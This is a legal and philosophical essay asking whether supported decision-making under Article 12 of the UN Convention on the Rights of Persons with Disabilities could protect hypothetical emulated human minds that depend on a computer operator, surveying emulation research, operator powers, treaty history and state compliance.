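# Supported decision-making under the disability rights convention as a model for emulated persons who depend on an operator

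## Emulated persons and their dependence on an operator

In supported decision-making, adults who need help with decisions still make them themselves, assisted by people they have chosen. A supporter may explain a lease in plain words, come along to the bank, or repeat what a doctor has been told. Under guardianship, an older arrangement and a form of substitute decision-making, a court appoints a guardian to decide some or all matters in the person's place. Lawyers distinguish mental capacity from legal capacity. Mental capacity is skill at making decisions, which varies with the person, the time and the setting. Legal capacity is the power to hold rights and to act on them with legal effect, for example by signing a contract or refusing a treatment. Guardianship takes away legal capacity on the ground that mental capacity is weak. Article 12 of the 2006 United Nations Convention on the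 Rights of Persons with Disabilities rejects that ground. Disabled adults keep their legal capacity on an equal basis with everyone else, and states must give them access to the help they need to use it.

An emulated person would be a human mind run as software from a detailed brain scan. No such person exists. If one did, she could make decisions as well as an ordinary adult and still depend for her continued existence on the operator, the party that controls the computer her mind runs on. Whether supported decision-making, which was designed for disabled adults, could protect her depends on how well it has worked for them and how closely her situation resembles theirs. A search found no published work that applies Article 12 to emulations, so each step from disability law to emulated persons is an inference.

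### Scanning, modeling and running a brain

The philosopher Anders Sandberg gave the standard description of whole brain emulation in a 2014 paper on its ethics. *Sims and Vulnerability* (Chomanski 2022) quotes it at length. Researchers scan a particular brain in detail, build a software model of its physiology, and run the model on suitable hardware. If the model is faithful enough, it has essentially the same internal causal structure as the original brain.

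*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes the steps of brain emulation in the order a laboratory would take them. Researchers first record activity in the living brain to learn how often its cells fire and in what patterns. After death, technicians fix the brain chemically, cut it into sections often only tens of nanometers thick, and image the sections under an electron microscope. Software traces the neurons from section to section, and people correct its errors. The product is a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which and through how many synapses. Programmers then typically model each neuron with a small set of equations, in which the neuron adds up incoming signals and fires past a threshold. They take the connections from the map and tune the model's other parameters against the earlier recordings. Finally, they run the model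 and connect it to a robot or to a simulated body in a simulated place, so that it receives sights and sounds and produces movement or speech.

The scan destroys the brain, so an emulated person would have no biological original to go back to. *Uploading the Mind*, a 2014 Live Science interview with Sandberg, describes making a human emulation as equivalent to assisted suicide with an unknown chance of success.

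Zanichelli and colleagues reserve the word "emulation" for a model that produces the original's behavior through the same internal causes, and call a model that only matches the outputs a simulation. For example, a language model trained on somebody's diary may write convincingly in the diarist's voice, but if a friend asks about a childhood event that the diary leaves out, it will probably make something up. An emulation would recall the event or report having no memory of it. An emulated person's choices would therefore come from her own memories and values, so the law would have a will to respect.

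By late 2026, the method has been partly applied to the fruit fly. Two maps now each cover the brain and nerve cord of a single adult fly, one female and the other male. Google Research, together with the Janelia research campus, announced the male map on September 3, 2026, in *A connectomics milestone*. Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system* puts the male map at more than 166,000 neurons.

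Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, turned the female map into a network of 172,433 simple model neurons, leaving every parameter at the value used in an earlier brain model. They connected the network to a simulated fly body through two fixed rules, one turning odors and approaching objects into sensory firing, the other turning motor firing into steps. Twenty simulated flies walked nine arenas with obstructing walls and reached, on average, 95% of the 32 odor sources. The figure fell to 18% when the team shuffled the wiring but kept each neuron's number of connections, and to 2% when they replayed the same leg commands with the senses switched off. The network could also learn in a limited way: weakening certain synapses under the control of dopamine turned approach to an odor into avoidance. The model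 was clearly wrong in some ways. An odor activated 68% of the cells in the fly's center for smell memory, compared with 5 to 10% in a living fly, until the team weakened one class of synapse.

The shuffled control matters because of an argument earlier in the year. In March the company Eon Systems drew wide attention by announcing that it had "uploaded" a fly. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) is more modest, describing a handful of behaviors and walking controllers trained separately to imitate real flies, and conceding that learning, hormones and inner states such as hunger are largely missing. Brunton, Tuthill and colleagues (2026), in *The digital sphinx*, then showed that a lifelike walk proves little. They connected the wiring of a nematode worm to the body of a fly, trained an artificial network to translate between the two, and got highly realistic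 fly walking. Philip Shiu, Eon's head of engineering, agreed in The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* that his company's model was not a full copy of a fly. Minnick and colleagues answer part of the worry, since they did not train the network to walk and the wrong wiring failed, but finding the source of a smell is a small part of what a fly does. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, reviewed a September craze for connecting the male map to video games and concluded flatly that nobody had uploaded a fly.

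By Zanichelli and colleagues' count, the largest piece of human brain mapped at the level of synapses by 2025 was about one cubic millimeter, or 0.00007% of the whole, and people had fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells. Images of an entire human brain would fill 2 to 2.8 billion terabytes. The McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?* reports that mapping a fly's brain took six years and that mapping a mouse's will take another 10 to 15. Davy Deng, one of the MIT researchers it interviews, points out that scientists have long had the complete wiring of a small worm but have still not managed to emulate its brain activity. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026) places a functional digital twin of the human brain on a twenty-year horizon. Computing scale may be a smaller obstacle than mapping, since *CerebroSim* (2026) describes a simulator for 100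 trillion synapses, roughly the number in a human brain. But a simulation of that size would not emulate any particular person without a map of that person's synapses.

No one knows whether an emulation would be conscious. Sandberg, quoted in BioEdge's *Great suffering software!*, advises assuming that an emulated system may have the same mental properties as the original and treating it accordingly. Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015) argue in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* that only psychological and social properties bear directly on moral status, so the material a mind runs on matters only through its effect on those. The philosopher Eric Mandelbaum, whose criticisms Chomanski reports, thinks consciousness might depend on the specific chemistry of neurons, in which case a model of cells and connections could leave it out. Supported decision-making requires someone to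 support, so the case for it has to assume that the emulated person is conscious and has an adult's abilities, which the evidence cannot yet settle. From here on, the term "emulated person" implies both. Early emulations might well fall short of this, and Sandberg expected flawed scans to produce some with brain damage, whom their makers would have a duty to look after. Those cases would be closer to the ones disability law already covers than the case of an emulated person with no impairment.

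### What an operator could do

Sandberg observed that anyone with access to the system could erase or change an emulated person's mental states, and that the person might have no control over the hardware running them. Schwitzgebel and Garza describe "godlike powers" over a conscious being in a simulated world. Together with Sandberg's remarks in interviews and talks, these accounts provide a list of what an operator could do.

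- The operator could pause the person. For her the pause would take no time at all. Outside, a friendship or the deadline for an appeal might have lapsed.
- The operator could slow her down. At a tenth of normal speed a year would feel like five weeks, and she could not hold an ordinary conversation with biological people. Gizmodo's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?*, a report on a talk Sandberg gave in 2013, raises the question of whether emulations have a right to run in real time.
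- The operator could copy her, perhaps without her ever finding out, and run several copies at once or keep one unrun as a snapshot, a stored record of her state at one moment. Sandberg wondered whether a contract or a marriage would then bind both copies.
- The operator could edit her, meaning change her memories, moods, values or abilities directly. Schwitzgebel and Garza mention a being's default level of happiness as one of the settings a maker might choose.
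- The operator could delete her, or put her back to an earlier snapshot. Sandberg described the second as a partial death, in which a person goes on without the memories formed since the backup.
- The operator could change her surroundings. In a simulated world this includes disasters, and events that would look like miracles to anyone inside.
- The operator could cut off her communication. Schwitzgebel and Garza describe a simulated being whose senses are input from elsewhere in the computer and whose actions are output back into it. Every letter to a friend or a lawyer would pass through that channel.

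Several of these powers have rough counterparts among biological people. Prisons stop letters, and nursing homes sedate residents. But an operator could combine the powers, and some combinations would leave no trace in the victim. If an operator mistreated someone and then restored a snapshot from the day before, the main witness would not remember the mistreatment. An operator could also put a proposal to a copy of someone, note her objections, delete her, and return to the original with a more persuasive pitch.

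An operator could end an emulated person's life without malice, simply to stop paying for the computer. Schwitzgebel and Garza imagine a man who pays $10 a month to maintain a conscious robot and decides he would rather have a magazine subscription. When the robot protests, he replies that it owes him its existence and should be thankful for the time it has had. They compare him to a couple who painlessly kill their son on his ninth birthday because they want to buy a boat. The couple argue that they would never have had him if they had known they would be paying until he was eighteen. Schwitzgebel and Garza hold that the two defenses have the same form, and they reject both. In their view, a person who brings such a mind into existence takes on a duty to support it, or at least to give it a fair start.

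### Vulnerability, and a childhood that does not end

Chomanski gives the dependence a more exact form. He starts from a definition by the political philosopher Nicholas Vrousalis, on which B is vulnerable to A when three conditions hold together:

1. B lacks something, x, that B needs in order to flourish or that is itself part of flourishing.
2. B can get x only from A.
3. A has the discretion to withhold x.

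Let x be time on a running computer. An emulated person needs it to have any life at all, so the first condition holds in its strongest form. The second holds if the operator has the only copy of her and the only machine allowed to run it. The third holds if no law or contract limits what the operator does with the machine, and Chomanski supposes that creators could withhold such things with little sanction. Other goods, such as contact with friends, also fit the definition. Editing fits less neatly because, unlike pausing, it does something to her rather than withholding something she needs. The conditions still hold, though, if we treat being left unedited as a good that only the operator can grant.

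Vrousalis defines vulnerability as all or nothing. Chomanski calls the case that meets this definition extreme vulnerability, and loosens each condition to allow for degrees. B is less vulnerable to A if B can get x from many independent suppliers, if x is helpful but not essential, or if rules prevent A from withholding x on a whim. An emulated person cannot learn to do without being run, so her vulnerability can be reduced only by increasing the number of possible operators or by limiting what an operator may decide. Supported decision-making would mainly limit what the operator may decide, by giving legal force to her decisions rather than the operator's on matters that are hers.

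Chomanski thinks the nearest comparison is small children, who come close to meeting all three conditions with respect to their caregivers. Philosophers dispute whether such vulnerability is good for children, but he expects them to agree that it would be bad for adults if it lasted indefinitely. An emulated person with the mental powers of a typical adult might be this vulnerable for her whole existence. Children become less dependent as their judgment and strength grow, but growing up would not end her dependence, because it has nothing to do with her judgment.

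Adults do make themselves dependent on other people, as when they fall in love or board a plane, and Chomanski considers whether this undermines the comparison. He replies that people do not generally need friends or lovers to stay alive, and that adults choose such ties, whereas nobody can agree to being created. The point about choice is weaker if emulation preserves identity, because the person who wakes up in the computer is then the one who signed up for the scan, and Chomanski notes that such people could arrange for protection beforehand. Even so, she would have agreed in advance to a dependence that, unlike an airline passenger's, has no known end, and the operator might later sell the business.

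Schwitzgebel and Garza run into a similar difficulty when they consider duties. They find the relationship between employer and employee too weak in most cases. The relationship between parent and child is closer, but it fits badly when the new being is capable of mature judgment from the start. They suggest that the best analogy may be a god and its creature when one party has profound control over the other's features and environment, but no legal system has rules for that relationship.

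An emulated person would still depend on an operator who was kind, and Chomanski uses a thought experiment to ask how much that matters. He imagines an undetectable device inside a person's body that lets someone else remotely alter that person's personality, intelligence and moods, or kill them. A genie offers a man named Balthasar the chance to let a frozen embryo grow into a child with a good chance at a decent life, on condition that the child carries the device and Balthasar alone controls it. Chomanski thinks it would be permissible for Balthasar to accept in a world where everyone reliably does what justice requires, but plainly not in a world of sadists. In the actual world, where most people are neither, the answer depends on what others can be expected to do with the power, and therefore on the institutions that restrain them. Philosophers in the republican tradition, for whom living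 at another's mercy is already a loss of freedom, could object even in the just world. Both views support limits that do not depend on the operator's good character.

### Between a welfare code and ordinary rights

Laws that protect laboratory animals by forbidding cruelty and setting standards of care are an inadequate model for protecting emulated persons. Chomanski notes that the US Animal Welfare Act excludes farm animals as well as rats and mice, the species researchers use most, and he cites scholars who find it underenforced. Even a well-enforced code would be too little, because somebody else would judge what is good for the protected being. Sandberg suggested giving virtual painkillers to emulated mice, which cannot be asked for their agreement, or leaving out their pain systems altogether. If an operator did the same to an adult without her agreement, it would be an unwanted edit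 to her mind, even if kindly meant. An operator could meet any standard of contentment by turning up her mood, while she lost the work and friends she would have chosen to keep.

The legislature could instead give emulated persons only the rights of any other adult. The Gizmodo article includes an early list of such rights, which its author had presented in 2010. It includes rights to privacy and self-determination, and rights against being shut down or having one's source code manipulated against one's will. Rights like these are often enough for a biological adult, because she can leave and find a lawyer. An emulated person may be unable to send a message unless the operator passes it on, and the operator could pause her until a hearing was over. A right against unwanted edits may also fail to protect her, since an edit can change what she wants. Even if she can make decisions well, she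 might still need someone independent of the operator to carry them out, and someone to check that they are her own.

Article 12 looks attractive for people in this position because it combines full legal capacity, which does not depend on passing a test of skill, with a right to help in using it and safeguards against helpers who abuse their position. Countries have tried versions of it, so there is also a record of where supporters helped and where they took over. However, the drafters were writing for people whose supporters cannot directly read or alter their memories.

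## What Article 12 requires

Article 12 has five paragraphs, and each places a duty on the states that have joined the convention. The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, the expert body that monitors the convention, interpreted those duties in *General comment No. 1 (2014)*. A general comment guides states but does not bind them in the way a treaty does. Some of the strongest demands come from the Committee rather than the treaty's text, and many governments have never accepted them.

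### The five paragraphs

Under paragraph 1, states reaffirm that disabled people have the right to recognition everywhere as persons before the law. A "person" here is anyone who can hold rights and duties. Series and Nilsson (2018), in *Article 12 CRPD*, trace this right to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and to the situation of colonized peoples, whom colonial regimes had denied legal personality. A state would breach this right by leaving a disabled child's birth unregistered or by barring a disabled adult from inheriting. The Committee warns that when no official record of a child exists, her death may have few legal consequences. An emulated person would similarly need a public record of her existence that the operator does not control. Otherwise the operator could delete her without anyone outside knowing that she had died.

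Paragraph 2 obliges states to recognize that disabled people have legal capacity on an equal basis with others in all aspects of life, including signing a lease, marrying and refusing an operation. According to Series and Nilsson, only one earlier UN human rights treaty had used the term "legal capacity", the 1979 convention on discrimination against women. It dealt with laws that barred a wife from borrowing money or signing a contract without her husband's consent. In one respect wives are a closer precedent for emulated persons than disabled adults are, because the law made them dependent even though they could decide as well as their husbands.

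Paragraph 3 requires states to take appropriate measures to give disabled people access to the support they may need in using their legal capacity. The treaty does not specify what form the support must take. The Committee's examples include trusted supporters, help from other disabled people, advocacy, interpreters, and the recognition of unusual ways of communicating. Support also includes a bank explaining its accounts in plain language, or someone helping a person write instructions for a time when she may be unable to communicate. The Committee holds that she should decide when the instructions take effect, and that they should not wait for a finding that she has lost mental capacity. She may also refuse support altogether.

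Paragraph 4 requires safeguards against abuse for every measure relating to the exercise of legal capacity. Each measure must respect the person's rights, will and preferences, fit her circumstances, last no longer than necessary, and be reviewed regularly by a court or another independent and impartial authority. It must also be free of conflicts of interest and of undue influence, meaning pressure, deception or manipulation by a supporter. If nobody can find out what a person wants, even after significant efforts, the Committee requires helpers to act on the best interpretation of her will and preferences rather than on her best interests. For example, a lifelong vegetarian in a coma should get vegetarian food through his feeding tube, even if the dietitian would have chosen something else. The safeguards must also leave people free to take risks and make mistakes.

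Paragraph 5 requires states to secure disabled people's equal right to own and inherit property, run their own finances and borrow from banks, and to make sure that nobody arbitrarily takes their property. An emulated person might rely on this paragraph more than most people do, since she could use her own money to pay for computer time or a different operator.

### Legal capacity without a test of skill

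The Committee divides legal capacity into standing, the power to hold rights, and agency, the power to act on them. A person uses her standing when she gets a birth certificate or a passport. Governments tend to grant disabled people standing and withhold agency, so a woman may own a house but be unable to sell it legally. The Committee insists that everyone has both and that they must not be separated. A lack of mental capacity, real or supposed, never justifies taking legal capacity away.

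Most legal systems take legal capacity away on that ground, and the Committee sorts their methods into three approaches. Under a status approach, a diagnosis is enough to remove it. For example, a bank clerk sees that a man has Down syndrome and refuses to open an account for him without asking him any questions. Under an outcome approach, other people judge the decision itself. For example, a woman turns down an operation, and her doctor thinks the choice is foolish and treats it as proof that she is unable to choose.

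Under a functional approach, an assessor looks at how the person reaches the decision. The best-known example is the test in the Mental Capacity Act 2005 of England and Wales, which is whether someone can understand the relevant information, retain it, use or weigh it, and communicate a decision. Suppose a man with a brain injury wants to rent a flat but keeps forgetting the lease's terms on giving notice. The assessor may conclude that he cannot sign it, although he could still choose his own doctor.

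The Committee rejects all three approaches, and does so again in *General Comment No. 6 on Equality and Non-discrimination*. The functional approach has the most defenders, because it seems to respect a person's choices, however odd, and restricts her only on matters she cannot handle. General Comment No. 1 objects that states apply it to disabled people in a discriminatory way, and that it assumes an assessor can accurately judge the inner workings of a human mind, then denies a basic right to anyone who fails the assessment.

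Defenders of functional tests say the tests don't discriminate, because anyone can fail one. Series and Nilsson report examples such as a heart patient whose medicine causes delirium and someone who gets drunk on a Saturday night, but they doubt that these comparisons answer the objection. The drunk person regains legal capacity by the next day, whereas the campaigners behind Article 12 were worried about forced medication, sterilization and life in an institution, which seldom happen to people without disabilities. Disabled people are also more likely to be tested. Staff who care for someone see her bad decisions and can start proceedings, while other people make theirs in private. An operator could likewise watch every decision an emulated person made.

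The Committee's doubt about whether anyone can judge what is in another person's mind is easier to attack. Criminal courts do this whenever they decide whether a defendant acted intentionally. Series and Nilsson credit this objection to the legal scholar John Dawson. An emulated person's operator could log everything that happened in her simulated brain, but even that log would not settle whether she had given a risk enough weight, because that depends partly on how much weight the assessor thinks it deserves.

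A better reason not to use functional tests on emulated persons is that the operator could make them fail. If an emulated person lost her legal capacity by failing, an operator who wanted control of her affairs would only have to damage her memory before the assessment. Under Article 12, she would keep her legal capacity and the damage would entitle her to more support.

### Ending guardianship and building support

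General Comment No. 1 gives three marks of substitute decision-making:

1. The law removes a person's legal capacity, even if only for a single decision.
2. Someone other than the person can appoint the decision-maker, even against the person's will.
3. The decision-maker acts on what others believe to be the person's objective best interests, not on the person's own will and preferences.

The 2014 text joined the marks with "and", which the Committee changed to "or" in *General comment No. 1 (2014) Corrigendum* (2018), so that any one mark is enough. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *CRPD corrections and updates* notes that the new wording covers a much wider range of laws, though it accepts that the Committee had meant this all along. Suppose a court puts a man's sister in charge of his savings over his objections, but orders her to follow his wishes rather than her own idea of what is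 good for him. This counts as substitute decision-making under the new wording, but might not have under the old wording because the third mark is missing.

The Committee requires states to abolish such arrangements as well as develop support. In its view, a country that keeps guardianship alongside a support service, perhaps for the people who are hardest to support, does not comply. Whether the treaty itself requires this is still disputed, especially for emergencies.

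A family or an institution can also take over a person's decisions without a court order. Series and Nilsson report that the Committee has criticized Kenya and Uganda for what it calls de facto guardianship, customs by which families stop disabled relatives from marrying, renting a house or buying food. General Comment No. 1 describes institutions whose directors hold the residents' legal capacity, which gives the institution all power over their lives. This is the closest parallel in the general comment to an operator's position. The Committee's remedy is to restore the residents' legal capacity and let them choose where to live and with whom. An emulated person could make that choice only if another machine were available to run her.

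In place of guardianship, states must build a system of support with nine features:

1. Everyone can get support, however much of it they need.
2. All support, including the most intensive, follows the person's will and preferences and not a view of her best interests.
3. A person's way of communicating is no barrier, even if it is unconventional and very few people understand it.
4. The law recognizes the supporters a person formally chooses, and the state helps to create support for people who are isolated. Outsiders, such as a bank, can check who a supporter is, and can challenge a supporter who seems to be acting against the person's wishes.
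5. Support costs the person little or nothing.
6. Nobody may use the fact that a person has support as a reason to limit her other rights, such as voting, marrying, having children, consenting to sex or medical treatment, or being free from detention.
7. The person can refuse support, and can end or change the relationship with a supporter at any time.
8. Safeguards cover every process relating to legal capacity and support, with the aim of making sure that others respect the person's will and preferences.
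9. Access to support does not depend on an assessment of mental capacity. States need new, non-discriminatory ways to find out who needs support and how much.

The list is meant to guard against supporters who take over and states that provide too little support. It doesn't require that the person be awake and able to meet her supporter, because people drafting rules for biological people wouldn't think to include this. An operator could defeat an emulated person's right to change supporters by pausing her until the new supporter gave up. She would need a tenth guarantee, that she is running and able to communicate whenever a decision about her has to be made.

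### Why cost is no excuse

Progressive realization allows states to fulfil many social and economic rights gradually, as their budgets allow. The Committee holds that this does not apply to Article 12, because equality before the law is a civil and political right, and such rights bind a state from the moment it ratifies. The Committee treats support as part of the same right, since some people cannot make use of equality before the law without help. A state must therefore start taking deliberate, well-planned steps at once.

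Reasonable accommodation is a separate duty to make adjustments for a particular disabled person, such as making a courtroom accessible. The convention's definition excludes adjustments that would impose a disproportionate or undue burden, so a small bank might lawfully decline to put in an elevator if the cost would ruin it. Paragraph 3 of Article 12 has no such exception, and the Committee concludes that the state's obligation to provide access to support is absolute. On that reading, the state could not cite the expense of supporters to refuse a customer of the same bank help in understanding her mortgage. The word "absolute" is the Committee's, though, and a government that disagreed could point out that paragraph 3 requires only "appropriate measures".

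If time on a computer counted as support, the state would have to provide it to an emulated person whatever the cost. But the Committee's examples of support all help people make decisions, express them or give them legal effect. They do not include food or housing, although people need those to make decisions too. Article 12 would more plausibly guarantee her a supporter, and enough running time to consult the supporter and decide, than indefinite running time on public hardware.

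### How states agreed on the text

Earlier UN documents treated guardianship as a protection. A 1971 declaration listed it among the rights of people with intellectual disabilities, and a 1991 resolution on mental illness called for a fair hearing before anyone lost legal capacity. Series and Nilsson cite the lawyer Gerard Quinn, who criticized this approach as "an ever more perfect and safeguarded process of loss".

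Governments negotiated the convention over eight sessions between 2002 and 2006, and disability organizations took an unusually large part. The organizations formed a caucus, argued among themselves, and presented governments with a common position. People with dementia, perhaps the largest group that Article 12 affects in rich countries, had little presence.

Many governments liked a Canadian draft that promised equality and support but let an independent authority appoint a representative to act in a person's place if it found her unable to exercise legal capacity even with support. The caucus rejected this. In January 2006 the chairman asked whether some extreme cases didn't call for a guardian, and the caucus replied that support ranges from zero to 100 percent. When he asked whether 100 percent support wasn't simply substituted decision-making, the caucus answered that a need for 100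 percent would become 99 percent, then 98, and so on.

That answer suits people who gain skill and confidence with practice, but is less convincing for somebody in a permanent coma. It also fits an emulated person badly, since her dependence on the operator does not come from a lack of skill.

Canada later proposed that the text not mention substitution. To break the remaining deadlock, a group of states wrote what became paragraph 4 by merging safeguards meant for guardianship with safeguards meant for support. Amita Dhanda, a legal scholar who took part, likened the result to a periscope in which each delegate could see what he or she wanted. The merger probably explains why paragraph 4 includes time limits and regular review, which suit a court order better than help from a friend.

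At the final session, a footnote appeared that nobody had negotiated. Under it, "legal capacity" in Arabic, Chinese and Russian would mean the capacity to hold rights rather than the capacity to act. States working in those languages could then have recognized disabled people's rights without letting them exercise those rights themselves. The disability organizations were appalled, and diplomats feared that a footnote in such a treaty would cause endless legal complications. After heated talks, the negotiators removed it. The adopted text doesn't explicitly permit or prohibit substitute decision-making, and supporters and opponents of the practice have searched the negotiating record for support ever since.

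### The conditions states attached

When a state ratifies a treaty, it can enter a reservation to exclude or change the effect of a provision, or a declaration to say how it understands one. The United Nations' official record of which states have joined the convention and on what terms, *Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities*, includes statements on Article 12 from at least eleven states.

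Australia and the Netherlands declared that they may use substitute decision-making as a last resort, subject to safeguards. Norway declared that it may also withdraw legal capacity or impose guardianship on the same conditions. Canada and Ireland made declarations that permit substitution, and added reservations in case anyone interprets Article 12 as requiring them to end it. Estonia and Poland interpret the article as allowing them to restrict the legal capacity of people who, in the state's view, cannot direct or control what they do. Kuwait makes legal capacity subject to the conditions of Kuwaiti law. Singapore keeps its own system of court and official supervision instead of the regular review in paragraph 4, and Canada also exempts some of its measures from that review. Georgia made a milder declaration that it will interpret Article 12 together with domestic law and other human rights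 treaties, in whatever way protects people most.

Egypt's declaration limits Article 12 for Egypt in the way the deleted footnote would have. Under it, disabled people can acquire rights and responsibilities but do not have the capacity to perform legal acts. An emulated person in the same position might own her snapshot but be unable to hire a lawyer to get it back from the operator.

These statements are not always a considered defense of guardianship. Series and Nilsson report that the Australian Law Reform Commission recommended withdrawing Australia's declaration, saying it came from conceptual confusion and was holding up reform.

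### How far states are from compliance

The Committee periodically reviews each party's record and publishes its findings. It found fault under Article 12 with all ten parties that *IDA's Compilation of CRPD Committee's Concluding Observations* (International Disability Alliance, 2025) lists for 2025: Canada, the Dominican Republic, the European Union, Finland, Kiribati, the Maldives, North Korea, Palau, Tuvalu and Viet Nam.

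Some of the faults the Committee found were crude. North Korean civil law takes a pure status approach, requiring people with certain physical disabilities to act through parents or guardians. Banks in the Dominican Republic classed blind customers as "illiterate" and required them to bring witnesses for every transaction. The Committee also criticized richer countries that already had some form of support. Finland has a service for supported decision-making, but local guidelines can limit access to it, and many people remain under guardianship. In Canada, the Committee found substitute decision-making in every jurisdiction. It also objected that British Columbia's mental health law, which deems some patients to have consented to treatment, goes beyond even what Canada's reservation allows.

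Disability Insider's *UN disability rights committee publishes findings on 5 nations* summarizes similar findings from the reviews that the Committee finished in August 2026. Chilean courts can still declare disabled people legally incapable, and the government still considers this protective. Slovakia is drafting a new civil code that keeps the best-interests principle and restrictions on legal capacity.

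The Committee considers the duties in Article 12 immediate, but even a willing state can be slow to meet them. Lithuania ratified the convention sixteen years before its latest review. In 2016 the Committee told it to repeal adult guardianship and replace it with support. Lithuania piloted a support service in six regions between 2019 and 2023, reaching more than 500 people, and the service now helps over 900. According to UN Geneva's *Experts of the Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities Welcome* (2026), a summary of the latest review, people had also brought 42 court cases, and judges had restored legal capacity fully or partly in 17 of them. But thousands of Lithuanians still live under full or partial restrictions, and the support service operates in only some regions. The head of the country's monitoring commission told the Committee that the reform under discussion would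 still let others decide for a person.

A few countries have gone further. UN Geneva's *Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities Commemorates the Twentieth Anniversary* (2026) reports that the UN's deputy human rights chief, Awa Dabo, named Peru, Colombia, Costa Rica and Spain at the convention's anniversary event in August 2026, though she spoke only of "first steps". Series and Nilsson wrote in 2018 that no state had entirely abolished substitute decision-making. Sweden no longer declares anyone legally incapable, but the Committee found that substitute decision-making may continue there in other forms.

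The Committee has little power to make states act quickly. By March 2026 the convention had 193 parties, making it the second most ratified human rights treaty. UN Geneva's *Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities Concludes Thirty-Fourth Session* (2026) describes a growing backlog of reports, with some states more than ten years late in submitting their first. Individuals can complain to the Committee only if their state has accepted an additional treaty, the Optional Protocol. At the March session the Committee examined six complaints and found violations in two. Lithuania's reviews in 2016 and 2026 were ten years apart, which would be a century for an emulated person running at ten times normal speed. An operator can pause or edit an emulated person in moments, so reviews at this pace would be of little use to her.

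## Whether the rule fits a person who is not disabled and not biological

Article 12 is about disabled people, but the Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities bases it on the wider principle, stated in General Comment No. 1, that everyone has legal standing and legal agency "simply by virtue of being human". If "human" is a biological term, the phrase excludes an emulated person, who has no cells. But the Committee was arguing against tests of skill, on the ground that every human being qualifies, and it had no reason to consider who else might. An emulated person could also fairly be called human, since her memories, values and habits of thought come from a particular human being. The wording doesn't settle whether she is included, and a court would probably want a legislature to decide.

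### What legislatures have done so far

The US states that have passed laws on personhood for software have ruled it out. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio* counts bills in twelve states since 2022 that declare AI systems non-conscious, bar them from legal personhood, or contain related provisions. Four have passed, in Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee. Idaho's was the first, and *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (2026) reports that its sponsor, Tammy Nichols, warned colleagues about orangutans with legal rights, trees that own themselves, and brothels with robot workers. Utah Code's *Legal personhood restricted* (2026) forbids government bodies to grant or recognize personhood for a list of things that includes AI, weather, plants and astronomical objects. The bill that enacted it, *Utah HB 249 (Utah Legal Personhood Amendments)*, defines personhood to include the legal status of a company as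 well as that of an individual, so Utah cannot give AI a company's status either.

These laws would cover an emulated person only if a mind copied from a human brain is "artificial intelligence", and the sponsors seem to have had other things in mind. A Kentucky bill, for example, would also stop people from using AI as a shield against criminal liability (James, 2026, *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*). But *Legal Personhood of Potential People* finds signs in the legislative history that Idaho's and Utah's lawmakers wanted personhood for *Homo sapiens* alone, and a judge who followed that history might well deny it to an emulated person. Tennessee's law goes further than a bar on personhood. AI Law Wiki's *News State AI Legislation Week April 24 2026* (2026) reports that it excludes AI from the legal meanings of "human being", "life" and "natural person",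 and that it passed the Senate by 26 votes to 6 and the House by 93 to 2. Article 12 would not help against such a law, because the United States has signed but not ratified the convention.

The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) objects that these laws are premature and close the question for good. A legislature that wanted to extend Article 12's rule to emulated persons would first have to deal with a death certificate. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025) quotes the United Nations' working definition of legal identity, under which a person's identity normally begins when an authority registers their birth and ends when it registers their death. Since the scan destroys the brain, officials would presumably have registered the biological person's death before the emulation started. The definition also lets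 a recognized authority confer an identity on someone whose birth nobody registered, so the legislature could register an emulated person that way. It would still have to decide whether she regains her old house and marriage or starts without them.

### Whether dependence on a computer is a disability

The question would be simpler if emulated persons already counted as disabled under the convention. Under Article 1, disabled people include those with long-term physical, mental, intellectual or sensory impairments which, in combination with various barriers, may keep them from taking part in society as equals. This is a version of the social model of disability. A man who cannot walk has an impairment, and the steps in front of the courthouse are a barrier. Once the city builds a ramp, he can get to his hearing even though his impairment hasn't changed.

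Much of an emulated person's situation fits this account. *The Right to Legal Agency* (Arstein-Kerslake and Flynn, 2017) argues that when people with cognitive disabilities depend on others, the cause is more often social barriers than the impairment itself. In its example, a woman who needs a personal assistant every day isn't dependent on her current one if she can easily hire another. She becomes dependent if her funding covers only one provider, or if trained assistants are hard to find. An emulated person likewise always needs some computer, but she needs a particular operator only because of arrangements that people have made, such as keeping the file format secret or treating her in law as the operator's property. She also has no body with which to walk into a police station, which one could call a physical impairment. The convention's preamble describes disability as an evolving concept,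 and the word "including" leaves room for cases the drafters did not foresee.

An emulated person may not meet the convention's definition of disability, because it requires an impairment as well as a barrier. She depends on an operator to keep her running, but biological people die within minutes without air, and nobody calls that need an impairment. While she is running, her mind works as well as a typical adult's. Her lack of a body is a deficit only if she is compared with biological people rather than with other emulated persons. If dependence on one powerful supplier were enough, a migrant worker whose visa is tied to her employer would also count as disabled, and the category would no longer be limited to the people the convention was meant for.

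The argument from impairment is probably the better reading of the treaty, but a legislature could enact the rule for emulated persons by name, without classifying them as impaired. That would be safer for them, because if their protection depended on an impairment, an operator could argue in court that a particular emulated person was in perfect health and therefore had no impairment.

An emulated person who was deaf or had early dementia when she was scanned would be disabled on any reading. An operator might want to correct the deafness while building the model. General Comment No. 1 treats disability as part of human diversity, and on that view the correction would need her agreement, like any other edit.

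### Help with deciding, for someone who can decide

Supported decision-making was meant to replace guardianship, which courts imposed on people they thought unable to decide. An emulated person can decide. If her operator announces that from Monday it will run her at a tenth of normal speed to save money, she can understand the notice, check it against her contract, find that it breaks two clauses, and object in writing within the hour. A supporter could go over the notice with her again, but that would not stop the operator from slowing her down on Monday.

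She lost because the operator controls the machine, and better reasoning would not have changed that. So the objection to borrowing from disability law is that it treats a lack of power as a lack of skill. Borrowing from it might even do harm, because an offer of help with decisions suggests that she needs it, and the operator could cite the support service as proof that it treats her well.

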